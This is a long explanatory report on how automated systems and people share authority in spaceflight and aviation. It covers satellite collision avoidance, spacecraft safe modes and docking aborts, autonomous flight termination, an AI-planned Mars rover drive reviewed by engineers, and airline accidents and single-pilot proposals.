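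For the test, the team planned to lower the alert threshold so that harmless conjunctions would trigger the system. People would monitor it, with the ability to stop it, and would handle any serious conjunction by hand. NASA reports that Starling accepted responsibility for avoiding a Starlink satellite during a close approach, then planned and carried out the manoeuvre by itself. This showed that the whole sequence could work in orbit. However, NASA describes only one such manoeuvre, between partners that had designed the system together, so it is weak evidence about how rival fleets would handle hundreds of conflicts.

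Faster screening has since become more widely available. The Office of Space Commerce announced in *Space Commerce Highlights* (2025) that test users of a new US government system could get results within minutes. SatNews' *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (2026) reports that SpaceX opened Stargaze to outside operators on 25 August. According to NASA's handbook, people on the ground must be able to stop any automated manoeuvre and to suspend automatic avoidance so that another operator can move its satellite.

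### Growing traffic

Critics worry that small risks will add up as fleets grow. In *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026), Hugh Lewis, who studies space sustainability at the University of Birmingham, says that each manoeuvre leaves a collision risk of about one in a million. He expects the Starlink fleet to have made a million manoeuvres as early as June 2027. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one collision over the million manoeuvres would be about 63%.

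That estimate is probably too high for SpaceX's current threshold. A remaining risk of one in a million would trigger another manoeuvre, so each conjunction should end with a risk below the threshold of 3 in 10 million. A million such conjunctions would give at most a 26% chance of a collision, although this leaves out conjunctions whose risk was too low to trigger a manoeuvre. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, caution that adding up collision probabilities may not give the true long-term rate of collisions. Lewis's broader point still holds, because the total remaining risk grows with the number of encounters even if the software handles each one correctly.

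Tommaso Sgobba, who directs an international space safety association, points out that doubling the number of satellites in a region roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could collide. Satellites within one fleet can keep to coordinated positions, so this increase matters most where different fleets overlap. Sgobba also says that changes in air drag make predictions so uncertain that satellites often maneuver to avoid collisions that would not have happened.

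Lewis suggests keeping large fleets at separate altitudes. This would prevent many close approaches between satellites, but the first company to occupy an altitude could then keep others out. Pultarova reports that China's Thousand Sails fleet is likely to share orbital regions with Starlink, and that SpaceX has applied to expand Starlink from about 10,000 satellites in June 2026 to 100,000.

SpaceX presents its manoeuvre count as a sign of caution and says that no operator can keep orbits safe alone. It argues that the public gets a misleading picture of the relative risks because few competitors have to publish similar figures, and it wants the regulator to require the same reports from everyone. Sgobba would go further and require companies, before they receive a licence, to forecast their manoeuvres and show that their satellites carry enough fuel and automation to perform them.

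## Aborts, safe modes and flight termination in spaceflight

Designers give a spacecraft different fault responses for different phases of flight, because the right response depends on what the vehicle is doing. A lander that shuts down its engine two kilometres above the Moon will crash, whereas a satellite that cancels an avoidance manoeuvre stays in orbit and its operators can try again.

### Safe mode in cruise

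A spacecraft coasting between planets can usually stop work for days without danger. If its computer detects a fault that a simple remedy cannot fix, it enters safe mode. The details vary, but a typical sequence is:

1. The computer stops the stored list of commands, since one of them may have caused the fault, and cancels any planned engine firing.
2. It turns off the instruments and other equipment that the spacecraft can do without.
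3. It replaces suspect units with spares, and may hand control to a backup computer.
4. It finds the Sun with simple sensors and turns the solar panels towards it.
5. It points an antenna at Earth and sends basic information about its condition at a low data rate.
6. It waits while engineers find the cause and restore normal operation step by step.

NASA's New Horizons probe entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it flew past Pluto. Its main computer had become overloaded while compressing old pictures and storing the commands for the flyby. The fault software switched to the backup computer and restored contact after about 80 minutes. Although radio signals took four and a half hours to travel each way, engineers returned the probe to normal operation by 7 July, with only some minor observations lost.

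### When the spacecraft has to carry on

The same pause during the flyby would have lost most of the mission's science, because the probe could not turn round. Engineers changed its instructions for those days so that, after a fault, the computer would switch to spare equipment and rejoin the list of commands at the right place without waiting for Earth.

Entering orbit leaves even less room for error, because a spacecraft that does not brake in time flies past the planet. When Cassini reached Saturn in 2004, it had to fire its engine for 96 minutes, and a signal took 84 minutes to reach Earth. It carried a second main engine, which the computer would have started if the first had stopped. The table compares typical responses in the two phases.

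| Fault | Response in cruise | Response while entering orbit |
|---|---|---|
| The main computer restarts | Enter safe mode and wait | A backup that is already running takes over and continues the burn |
| The engine stops | Cancel the burn | Restart it or use the spare, and burn for longer to make up the loss |
| A sensor gives one odd reading | Switch to the spare sensor | Ignore the reading unless it persists |
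| An instrument draws too much power | Turn it off and investigate | Engineers have turned it off beforehand |

Designers leave enabled some of the responses that can stop the engine, because some faults would destroy the spacecraft if the burn continued. In December 2010, a blocked valve starved the engine of Japan's Akatsuki probe of fuel as it braked at Venus. The damaged engine pushed the probe off its heading, and the computer ended the planned 12-minute burn after less than three minutes. Akatsuki missed Venus, but stopping the burn may have saved it for a second attempt five years later, when it entered orbit using its small thrusters.

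### Approaching a space station

A spacecraft about to dock can usually retreat if it does so early enough. The International Space Station has two imaginary boundaries around it. The outer one is four kilometres long and two kilometres wide and deep, according to NASA's *Crew Dragon Exits Station’s Approach Ellipsoid* (2020). The inner one is a keep-out zone with a radius of 200 metres. Reesman and Rogers (2018) say in *Getting in Your Space* that visiting vehicles may generally enter this zone only with approval and along a defined corridor. A vehicle that drifts out of the corridor has to stop or back away.

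Vehicles also pause at hold points so that people and software can check the vehicle before it continues. Spaceflight Now's *Dragon rendezvous profile* shows that early cargo flights of SpaceX's Dragon held at 30 and 10 metres from the space station. Earlier in the approach, at 250 metres, the station's astronauts checked that their commands to hold or abort worked. Orbital Express, a US military experiment in 2007, let operators choose whether the spacecraft should wait for approval at every hold point, only at the major ones or at none.

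An engine failure is less dangerous if the vehicle is on a passively safe path, one that misses the station without any further thrust. Approaching from below helps, because lower orbits are faster. If a vehicle holding 200 metres below the station lost its engines, it would drift to about 330 metres below and 60 metres ahead in ten minutes. After one orbit, or about 93 minutes, it would be 7.5 kilometres ahead.

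A vehicle that loses its engines while approaching a station from the front will drift clear only if it is still far enough away. If the engines fail when the vehicle is 200 metres ahead and closing at 0.1 metres per second, it is moving slightly slower than the station, so it sinks into a lower, faster orbit. It comes about 40 metres closer before it begins to pull ahead again. If they fail at 30 metres, the vehicle reaches the station in five and a half minutes, having sunk only about 12 metres, so it may still hit part of the structure.

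In the last stretch, then, a vehicle needs working thrusters to escape. According to Reesman and Rogers, the escape manoeuvre must take the vehicle outside the outer boundary within 90 minutes, and the new path must stay passively safe for 24 hours.

An early automatic retreat does little harm. In February 2017, a cargo Dragon automatically aborted its approach to the International Space Station because of an apparent relative navigation error, according to Carreau's *SpaceX Dragon Aborts First ISS Rendezvous Attempt*. It reached the station the next day.

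But a spacecraft can retreat only if its software detects that it is too close. NASA's DART spacecraft, launched in 2005 to approach a communications satellite by itself, used far more propellant than planned and bumped into the satellite. NASA's investigators found that its collision-avoidance software used the same inaccurate position and speed estimates as its guidance system. DART could not receive commands, so controllers could not intervene.

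### What people can command on Starliner

Boeing's Starliner capsule, which carries astronauts to the International Space Station, can fly a whole mission automatically. *Automated Software for Crewed Spacecraft* (Dempsey, Van Cise and colleagues, 2021) describes its software as a set of sequencers, programs that work through a list of steps, each of which waits for a trigger such as a distance from the station. The astronauts normally have only one task, releasing the parachutes after landing, which is left to them because NASA feared that software might do it too early. They can still override the automation in every phase.

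| Who or what | Main options |
|---|---|
| Onboard software | Switches to spare units, and can jump to a prepared sequence such as a rendezvous abort |
| Crew | Can fly manually, or jump to an abort or an emergency landing |
| Ground controllers | Can make the same jumps, block a step, force the sequencer past a step or send a different engine burn |
| Station crew | On the uncrewed test flight, could order an abort if the capsule broke preset limits |

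The first test flight, in 2019, carried no crew, so Boeing needed other safeguards in their place. Ground controllers took over where they had time to react. For situations that left too little time, engineers changed the software, for instance to abort the rendezvous if one computer failed near the station. The capsule would also stop outside the keep-out zone until controllers told the sequencer to continue.

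Overriding a sequencer can have unexpected effects. In one simulation, controllers blocked a step they knew would fail. That step contained the trigger that held back the later commands, so the software ran them immediately and began configuring the capsule for re-entry too early.

The test flight never reached the station. A software error had started the mission clock about 11 hours before launch, so by the computer's clock, the time for the burn that should have put Starliner into orbit had already passed. Controllers tried to command a replacement burn, but interference kept interrupting the radio link and some of the commands did not arrive in time. The capsule fired its thrusters while pointing the wrong way, and it reached a stable orbit with too little propellant left to dock.

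Starliner's first flight with astronauts, in June 2024, showed that retreat is not always the safest choice. As the capsule approached the station, its fault software shut down five thrusters it judged to have failed. The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that the capsule could no longer move towards the station and had less control over pitch and yaw. Controllers and crew recovered four of the thrusters, and Starliner docked. NASA's administrator, quoted by NASASpaceflight (2026), said they had "appropriately challenged" the flight rules.

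The investigators NASA appointed agreed with the decision to dock. They judged that backing away for another attempt, or returning to Earth at once, could have made the thruster problems worse and put the crew at greater risk. According to the report's summary, which SpaceQ reproduces, manual flying did not specifically cause the shutdowns.

Turning off a faulty thruster keeps it from firing at the wrong moment, but turning off five by the same rule took away control that the capsule might have needed to retreat. Three years earlier, Dempsey and colleagues had described a similar danger, that the automation could power off the last working unit in a redundant system. A fault response for docking therefore has to account for the equipment that remains, and may have to keep a suspect thruster available.

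### Finding a safe place to land

A lander cannot wait at a hold point for long, because hovering uses propellant. Maps made from orbit miss small rocks, so some landers scan for hazards on the way down. The software maps the ground with cameras or lasers, rules out places that are too steep or rough, and selects one of the remaining places within reach. Guidance then computes a new path, for example with the convex optimisation used for landing rockets.

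Firefly Aerospace's Blue Ghost landed autonomously on the Moon on 2 March 2025. Controllers ordered the descent from an orbit 100 kilometres high, and the lander touched down 67 minutes later with no control manoeuvres from the ground, according to DLR's *Blue Ghost approaches over the far side of the Moon*. FOX Weather's *Firefly's Blue Ghost begins operations on the Moon after upright lunar landing* reports that it avoided two hazards on the way. Before the flight, Firefly had tested the vision system by flying it on a drone over an artificial moonscape of about an acre, according to Jatan.Space's *Moon Monday #215*. The company said the lander came down within its 100-metre target.

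The time needed for a diversion determines how early the lander must find a hazard. If it accelerates sideways for half the distance *d* and brakes for the other half, with acceleration *a*, the diversion takes

*t* = 2√(*d*/*a*).

A lander descending to the Moon that tilts by 30 degrees, while its engine still supports its weight, accelerates sideways at about 0.94 m/s². Moving 50 metres sideways and stopping then takes nearly 15 seconds. At a descent rate of 5 metres per second, the lander loses 73 metres of altitude in that time. If it first detects a hazard at an altitude of 50 metres, it therefore cannot move 50 metres aside before touching down unless it has propellant to slow its descent or hover.

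Four days after Blue Ghost landed, Intuitive Machines' Athena came to rest on its side in a crater near the Moon's south pole, about 250 metres from its target. Its solar panels could not recharge it, and the mission ended within a day. The company later named three causes: noisy, distorted readings from the laser altimeters, long shadows cast by the low Sun, and craters that looked different up close than in the orbital pictures the software used to recognise them.

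Athena's software had no reliable altitude reading when it needed one, and the same was true of Schiaparelli and ispace's first lander. Intuitive Machines planned to add a different kind of altimeter and a speed sensor that does not depend on sunlight. Blue Ghost landed on a well-lit plain, so its success does not show that its vision system would have worked at the pole.

Neither lander could have returned to orbit from near the surface. Most robotic landers carry only enough propellant to land, so they are committed soon after the main braking burn begins. A crewed lander can have a separate ascent engine, but even that cannot save it below a certain height. Let *v* be the sink rate when the descent engine fails, *τ* the time needed to separate and start the ascent engine, *g* the Moon's gravity and *a* the net upward acceleration afterwards. The minimum height is

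*h* = *vτ* + *gτ*²/2 + (*v* + *gτ*)²/2*a*.

If *τ* is 2 seconds, *g* is 1.62 m/s² and *a* is 1.7 m/s², a lander sinking at 5 metres per second needs 33 metres of height to abort. At 1 metre per second, it needs about 11 metres. If the lander is too low to abort, the best response to most faults is to continue the landing.

### Destroying a rocket that leaves its course

A rocket that strays towards a town cannot stop or wait, so rockets carry a flight termination system, which cuts off the engines or breaks the rocket apart with explosives. For decades safety officers watched the flight by radar and radio, and sent the termination command themselves. According to Mobility Engineering's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*, configuring a launch range took days, and the range could then handle only one rocket at a time.

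In an autonomous system, a computer on the rocket decides whether to end the flight. A presentation published by UNOOSA, the UN's office for outer space affairs, describes the US version as a self-contained unit with redundant processors that receive satellite and inertial navigation data. Engineers keep the unit separate from the rocket's guidance system so that the two do not share errors. Several times a second, the computer calculates where the rocket would fall if its engines stopped at that moment. If that impact point crosses a preset boundary, the computer ends the flight.

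The impact point moves much faster than the rocket. Suppose a rocket is 40 kilometres up, climbing at 1,000 metres per second and moving sideways at the same speed. If its engines stopped, it would land 238 kilometres downrange, ignoring air resistance and the Earth's curve. If it instead gains 30 metres per second of sideways speed over the next second, the impact point moves about 9 kilometres. An officer who takes three seconds to react would need a margin of 27 kilometres for that delay alone. NASA's *Autonomous Flight Safety System* lists a shorter reaction time among the project's aims, along with lower costs and launches from places without tracking equipment.

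Range safety officials still make the important decisions, but they do so before launch. Bull and Lanzi explain in *An Autonomous Flight Safety System* that engineers configure the system with rules that range safety has agreed for the flight. The system can also run alongside human officers, so engineers can compare its decisions with theirs before relying on it. NASA flew an early version on a small research rocket in 2006. In February 2017 a Falcon 9 became the first rocket to launch from Florida with an autonomous system in charge. It carried the Dragon that broke off its approach to the station a few days later.

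Approval also requires evidence that the hardware will work. The usual US standard is 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence. Proving this by testing complete systems alone would take about 3,000 tests without a failure, so engineers must also rely on component tests and analysis. Mobility Engineering reports that one unit went through four years of development, hundreds of mandatory tests and several test flights.

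Even a correct decision to destroy a rocket may not end its flight promptly. On Starship's first full test flight, in April 2023, the autonomous system fired its explosives, but the rocket took roughly 40 seconds to break up. SpaceX strengthened the charges before the next flight.

Designers have to weigh the risk of failing to terminate a dangerous flight, which could kill people on the ground, against the risk of destroying a healthy rocket. For example, each of two independent computers might fail to act in 1 of 1,000 emergencies and act wrongly on 1 of 10,000 normal flights.

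| Rule | Missed terminations | Wrong terminations |
|---|---|---|
| Either computer can end the flight | 1 in a million emergencies | 1 in 5,000 normal flights |
| Both computers must agree | 1 in 500 emergencies | 1 in 100 million normal flights |

The first rule protects the public better, and a launch company may accept losing an occasional rocket over an empty sea. The second rule makes sense only where failing to terminate a flight when necessary would do little harm.

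The same choice arises when a rocket's navigation data is lost. The rocket may still be on course, so the rules can let it keep flying until the earliest moment it could endanger anyone. If its impact point were 90 kilometres from a boundary and moving towards it at up to 9 kilometres per second, the limit would be ten seconds.

People also end flights by mistake. In May 2017, safety officers terminated the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron after they lost its tracking data. The rocket was on course, but a contractor had misconfigured the ground equipment. An autonomous system would have avoided this error because it needs no data link to the ground, although it could make the same mistake if its sensors failed.

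On a crewed rocket, a wrong termination could kill the astronauts, so the capsule must have time to escape before the rocket breaks up. According to the UNOOSA presentation, the system on a crewed flight could either make the decision or advise the crew. On Starliner, the time available determines whether software or people decide to escape. Software on its Atlas V rocket can trigger the escape when the rocket is failing too fast for a person to respond. For a cabin leak, the commander or ground control decides, because escaping is dangerous and a leak usually leaves time to judge whether escape is necessary.

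## What authority people keep

People decided beforehand which escapes Starliner's software may trigger by itself and which it must leave to the commander or ground control. People exercise much of their authority over automatic flight in this way, by setting the limits, deciding whether to begin, and sometimes approving the whole plan beforehand. They may also be able to override the software in flight, and they can change its rules afterwards.

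### Limits and starting conditions

SpaceX's satellites moved more than 200,000 times in six months, and a single collision threshold determined when they did so. An engineer who spends a day reconsidering that threshold therefore affects far more flights than an analyst who spends the day checking individual manoeuvres.

Mistakes in a limit repeat just as widely. TCAS II kept suppressing advisories near the ground after newer transponders had removed much of the reason for it, and the crew of the jet over the Potomac could not change that with 20 seconds left. Engineers who set a limit should record why they chose it, so that their successors can notice when the reason no longer applies.

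The decision to begin is often the last one people can make without hurry. Controllers ordered the Blue Ghost lander down from lunar orbit and sent no manoeuvre commands after that. Strict starting conditions help because they rule out situations that would need human judgement later, such as a descent towards unmapped ground.

### Approving a plan in advance

For 28 years, human drivers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) have planned the routes of Mars rovers on Earth and sent them up as a list of waypoints. On 8 and 10 December 2025 the Perseverance rover followed waypoints from a language model instead. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports drives of 210 and 246 metres, planned with Claude, a model made by the company Anthropic. The work went through these steps:

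1. Engineers gave the model pictures from orbit, data on slopes, and what they had learned from years of driving the rover.
2. The model identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, joined ten-metre segments into a path, and revised it.
3. It wrote the path as commands in the rover's own programming language.
4. Engineers ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, including its predicted positions.
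5. They reviewed the route, made small changes and sent it to Mars.

The rover also has conventional software that steers it around obstacles between waypoints.

People altered the route, although JPL describes it as made without input from human planners. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, pictures taken from the ground, which the model had not seen, gave a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, and the drivers divided the route there more finely. If the reviewers had looked only at the pictures from orbit, they could easily have missed the same detail, just as a monitor misses an error in a sensor it shares with the controller.

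People could approve the rover's drives only in advance. The second drive took two and a half hours, at an average of about 1.6 metres per minute. With a signal delay of 20 minutes each way, if a driver saw a hazard in a picture and ordered a stop, the order would have reached the rover 40 minutes after it sent the picture. The rover could have covered another 66 metres by then. People also had time to check the plan, because the rover could safely wait. A poor plan can still end a mission. In 2009 the Spirit rover drove into soft sand and never got out.

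The engineers estimate that the model will halve the time they spend planning routes. If planning took four hours and review took one, halving the planning time would raise review from a fifth of the work to a third, and managers looking for further savings would probably try to shorten review next. Two successful drives are too few to show how often the model proposes a dangerous route or how often reviewers miss one. JPL could test the reviewers by planting errors in some practice plans and counting how many they catch.

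### A mission without commands

AstroForge, a Californian company that wants to mine asteroids, promises that its Autonomy-1 spacecraft will complete its mission after separation "without a single command from the ground" (Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*). According to Футуро's *Компанія з видобутку копалин на астероїдах у 2027 році запустить першу*, software called Solo will control the spacecraft, which will fly on the first launch of Stoke Space's Nova rocket, planned for early 2027. Spider's Web's *Początek nowej ery na orbicie. Zrezygnują z ludzi i zarobią wielkie pieniądze* (2026) reports that people on the ground will be able to watch but will not send orders.

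People still choose the goal, write the software and decide whether to launch. They give up the chance to correct a mistake in any of these later, though time is rarely so short that they have to. A coasting spacecraft can usually wait for days, as New Horizons did while engineers dealt with its overloaded computer. AstroForge's chief executive, Matt Gialich, presents removing the operator as an aim in itself. Doing so would probably save money, since a company with many spacecraft would need fewer controllers and less time on large antennas.

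Doing without commands from the ground removes one source of accidents. In 1988 the Soviet Union lost its Phobos 1 probe after controllers sent a faulty command that switched off its orientation control. But engineers have also used commands to rescue many spacecraft from faults that nobody had foreseen.

AstroForge's own record supports both sides. Its first spacecraft developed a wobble that the company expected to cut off communication permanently, according to Payload's *Astroforge Provides an Update on Its Brokkr-1 Demo Mission*. The company lost contact with its second within about a day of launch in February 2025. Capable onboard software is most valuable when the radio link fails, but a young company's spacecraft also have more undiscovered faults for people to correct. A spacecraft that carried a command receiver as a reserve but never used it would test the same software at less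 risk.

### Pilots as the fallback

Airliner designers have often relied on the crew to handle what the automation cannot. The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents killed 346 people after Boeing misjudged how crews would respond. The aircraft had a function called MCAS that moved the tailplane to push the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high. It used only one sensor at a time. Boeing assumed that if MCAS acted wrongly, pilots would recognise the movement within seconds, pull back on the control column, trim against it and, if it continued, cut power to the trim motor.

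The US National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019 that Boeing had tested its assumption about how pilots would respond by simulating the tailplane movement alone. A false angle-of-attack reading has several other effects. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high. From take-off onwards, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' speed and height readings disagreed. The captain trimmed against MCAS more than 20 times, but it started again after each correction. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short, and the aircraft dived into the sea. Indonesia's investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about the crew had followed industry guidelines but were wrong.

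In March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 cut power to the trim motor. They then had to move the tailplane with a hand wheel, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn it. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. US investigators criticised the crew for leaving the engines at high thrust, which had increased the speed. Even so, the override worked in only some of the conditions in which a crew might need it.

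The crew of Air France flight 447 faced a simpler fault. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the Airbus A330's speed sensors at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without stall protection. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. This timeline follows the final report of the BEA, the French investigators.

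| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| First seconds | The pilot flying pulls the nose up, and the aircraft starts to climb |
| 46 seconds | A stall warning begins and sounds for 54 seconds |
| About 1 minute | The speed readings are valid again |
| Just over 1½ minutes | The captain returns to the cockpit |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea, killing all 228 people on board |

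If the crew had kept the nose and thrust roughly where they were, the aircraft would probably have flown safely through the fault. Other crews had lost their speed readings in cruise and kept control, but these co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The stall warning also misled them. The computer rejected angle-of-attack data when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped when the stall was deepest and returned when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

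The autopilot disconnected when the crew had the least reliable information. A designer who relies on people as the fallback has to test that handover with all the alerts that would really sound and a crew that does not expect them.

### How well pilots keep their skills

Experiments suggest that automation erodes some flying skills much more than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument.

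Pilots' manual flying also gets worse when they rarely practise it. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) asked 126 airline pilots to fly an approach by hand in a simulator, without the computed guidance that normally shows them how to steer. Pilots with less recent practice flew less precisely. These were typically long-haul pilots, who make few landings. Other differences between the groups may explain part of the result, but the large, random sample makes the study stronger than most studies of pilots.

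Both results are relevant to Air France 447, where the crew had trouble diagnosing the problem as well as handling the aircraft. Airlines can have pilots fly by hand more often, but pilots who practise only in good weather with working instruments will not practise diagnosing problems.

### When a person contradicts the software

A human order can also make an automatic manoeuvre dangerous. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested, and he noticed the conflict late. About 43 seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS II told the Tupolev to climb and the freighter to descend.

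The freighter's crew followed their TCAS instruction. One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, but the crew kept descending and the controller repeated his order. He did not know what instructions TCAS had given either crew. The aircraft collided at about 35,000 feet, and all 71 people on board the two planes died.

The aircraft would probably have avoided each other if the Tupolev had descended while the freighter stayed level, or if both crews had followed TCAS. They collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the freighter's crew followed TCAS. Germany's investigators blamed the controller's late order and the Tupolev crew's decision to follow it, but also found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Regulators have since clarified that a TCAS advisory takes priority over a controller's instruction,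 and a later version of TCAS II is better at reversing its advisories when one aircraft manoeuvres against them.

The European radar data described earlier suggest that a clear rule is not enough, since pilots were correctly following only about 55% of advisories after eight seconds. If two crews each complied at that rate independently, both would comply in about 30% of encounters.

### One pilot in the cruise

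People now dispute how much a second pilot adds to an airline crew. Travel Tomorrow reports that Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 for approval of flights on which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other rests. Both pilots would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing. Regulators call this extended minimum-crew operations, or eMCO. Airlines now carry extra pilots on very long flights so that some can sleep, and eMCO could reduce how many they need. Flights with only one pilot from start to finish would be a later step.

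Airbus argues that new technology would let crews organise their time better during the cruise. According to AviTrader, the candidates were the most advanced airliners, such as the A350 and perhaps the Boeing 787 and 777X. Supporters can also point out that pilots already fly alone while a colleague naps or uses the toilet, and that having two pilots did not prevent the crash of Air France 447.

Pilots' unions reply that the second pilot checks the first pilot's work, shares the work in an emergency and takes over if the first collapses. The European Cockpit Association warns in a position paper that putting economic gains first tends to harm safety. Unions want to protect jobs and manufacturers want to sell aircraft, so independent evidence matters more than either side's motives.

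EASA commissioned a study of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) from Dutch and German aerospace researchers, among others. Its *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concluded that eMCO could not currently be shown to be as safe as flying with two pilots.

| Issue | Two pilots today | One pilot in the cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Length of rest | A nap of up to 45 minutes in the cockpit, then 20 minutes to recover | A period of 120–150 minutes |
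| Grogginess after waking | The other pilot is already at work, though alone | The only rested help may be impaired for up to 35 minutes |
| A pilot collapses | A colleague notices after about 90 seconds on average, according to one simulation | Sensors are not yet as reliable as a colleague |
| Mistakes | The other pilot can check decisions | The pilot mostly has to check their own |
| Toilet breaks | The other pilot takes over | The pilot must stay strapped in, although the average gap between breaks is little more than two hours |

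*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes a related experiment in which nine crews flew an A350 simulator in September 2024. Each crew had one flight on which a passenger's illness grew worse and another on which two hydraulic systems failed. One pilot began each flight alone. The other returned about two minutes after a call for help, but was not supposed to act or take part in decisions until 15 minutes after the call, to represent the time needed to wake up fully.

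Most pilots coped, and several credited the A350's automation, saying an older aircraft would have been much harder. But three of the nine pilots flying rated their mental workload during the hydraulic failure between 8 and 10, close to their limit. One accidentally switched off the autopilot and noticed only because another alert sounded. Another chose a closed airport for a diversion and discovered the mistake while explaining the decision to the returning colleague.

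The returning pilots also found it hard to sit and watch. Five of the nine broke the 15-minute rule during the medical emergency, and six broke it during the hydraulic failure. A safety case therefore cannot realistically depend on a groggy captain staying out of an emergency. Many of the pilots also expected to hesitate before waking a colleague, especially a captain, for something that might be trivial.

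Nine crews are too few to estimate how often such mistakes would happen, and two-pilot crews make mistakes too. In a separate A320 experiment, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not it interrupted a period of solo flying. The A350 test was also easier than a real flight in one way, because the resting pilots had waited in a briefing room or coffee bar and had not slept. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of all their planned systems, so the study's conclusion applies mainly to current cockpits.

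The study's final report also expects no economic benefit, because it assumes that the legal limits on pilots' working hours will stay the same. Raising those limits could change this, but some pilots in the simulator study feared that a flight might then depend on the solo period. Calling the other pilot back might prevent the aircraft from reaching its destination within the permitted hours, which would be one more reason to delay the call.

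EASA now wants manufacturers to prove new cockpit technology with two pilots on board before it considers removing one. Goytia (2025) reports in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* that the agency has postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030. Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, expects projects such as Airbus's DragonFly to remain at the research stage for some years without support from regulators.

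The unions' campaign has continued, and in December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation joined pilots in demanding at least two pilots on every passenger flight deck (ITF, *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*). US policy on small jets has also moved towards larger crews. The FAA ended a 40-year-old exemption that had let one pilot fly some Cessna Citation business jets, a change that affects about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*).

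Both sides of the debate over reduced crews can cite fatigue. *Fatigue des pilotes européens, l’alerte des cockpits* (Brémont, 2026) describes a European Cockpit Association survey of nearly 7,200 pilots, in which about three-quarters reported at least one brief, involuntary sleep in the cockpit during the previous four weeks. The true share could be lower, because the association opposes reduced crews and tired pilots may have been more likely to answer. If such sleeps are anywhere near that common, a pilot flying alone needs a reliable alertness monitor. Longer rest periods might also leave pilots less tired, but the EASA study could not determine whether they would.

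### When an override adds safety

Letting a person override the software helps only if that person corrects more errors than they introduce. Let *p* be the share of automatic interventions that are wrong, *d* the share of those that the person corrects, and *w* the share of correct interventions that the person wrongly overrides. If both kinds of error do equal harm, an override adds safety when

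*pd* > (1 − *p*)*w*.

Suppose people correct 90% of the software's wrong interventions and wrongly override 1% of its correct ones. If the software is wrong one time in ten, people prevent ten times as many errors as they cause. If it is wrong one time in a thousand, they cause 11 times as many as they prevent. An override that improves safety at first can therefore reduce it as the software gets better.

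However, the two kinds of error rarely do equal harm. A pilot who ignores a collision advisory will usually miss the other aircraft anyway, but a pilot who fails to stop a faulty nose-down command may die. Designers also influence *d* and *w*. People are more likely to override correctly if they have information that the software lacks and enough time to use it. The Perseverance drivers had such information, but the controller at Überlingen had neither the information nor the time.

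The accidents also suggest how an override should work. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the electric trim from pushing the nose down. Boeing disabled this for MCAS, so pilots who naturally pulled back could no longer stop the trim that way. After the accidents, Boeing made MCAS compare two sensors, act only once in each event, and never push harder than the pilots could counter with the column alone. The last change protects the crew even if they do not understand what has gone wrong.

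Everyone must also know who is in control. During Air France 447's descent, one co-pilot said he was taking control and pressed a button to do so, but the other silently took it back almost at once. The side-sticks on that aircraft do not move together, so neither pilot can feel what the other is doing.

EASA's proposed categories for AI distinguish automation that people can override from automation that they cannot. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, who heads training at a Spanish flying school, says the agency expects to approve the first kind no earlier than 2035 and the second in 2050. The European Cockpit Association wants humans to remain the only decision-makers. That is reasonable for choosing a diversion airport, where there is usually time to think, but it would deny an unconscious pilot the protection of an automatic pull-up.

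### Reviewing what happened

An override can also reveal a fault in time to protect the next flight. The day before Lion Air 610 crashed, another crew faced the same MCAS fault in the same aircraft. They cut power to the trim motor and flew on to Jakarta. They described some of the symptoms in the aircraft's log but left out the shaking control column and the procedure they had used. Maintenance engineers did not find the real fault, and the next crew took off without knowing how the previous crew had kept control.

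The Überlingen collision also had a precedent. In January 2001 the crew of a Japan Airlines 747 followed a controller's order to descend despite a TCAS advisory to climb. The plane narrowly missed another of the airline's jets, and the violent manoeuvre injured about 100 people. Japanese investigators published their report in July 2002, days after the Überlingen collision. Operators who record every override and ignored advisory can look for such conflicts within days and warn other crews before a full investigation is complete.

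## Testing and mathematical proof before flight

Operators who record every override may catch a fault before it causes a second accident, but engineers would rather find it before the first operational flight. Test flights alone cannot do this because the most dangerous failures are too rare to show up reliably.

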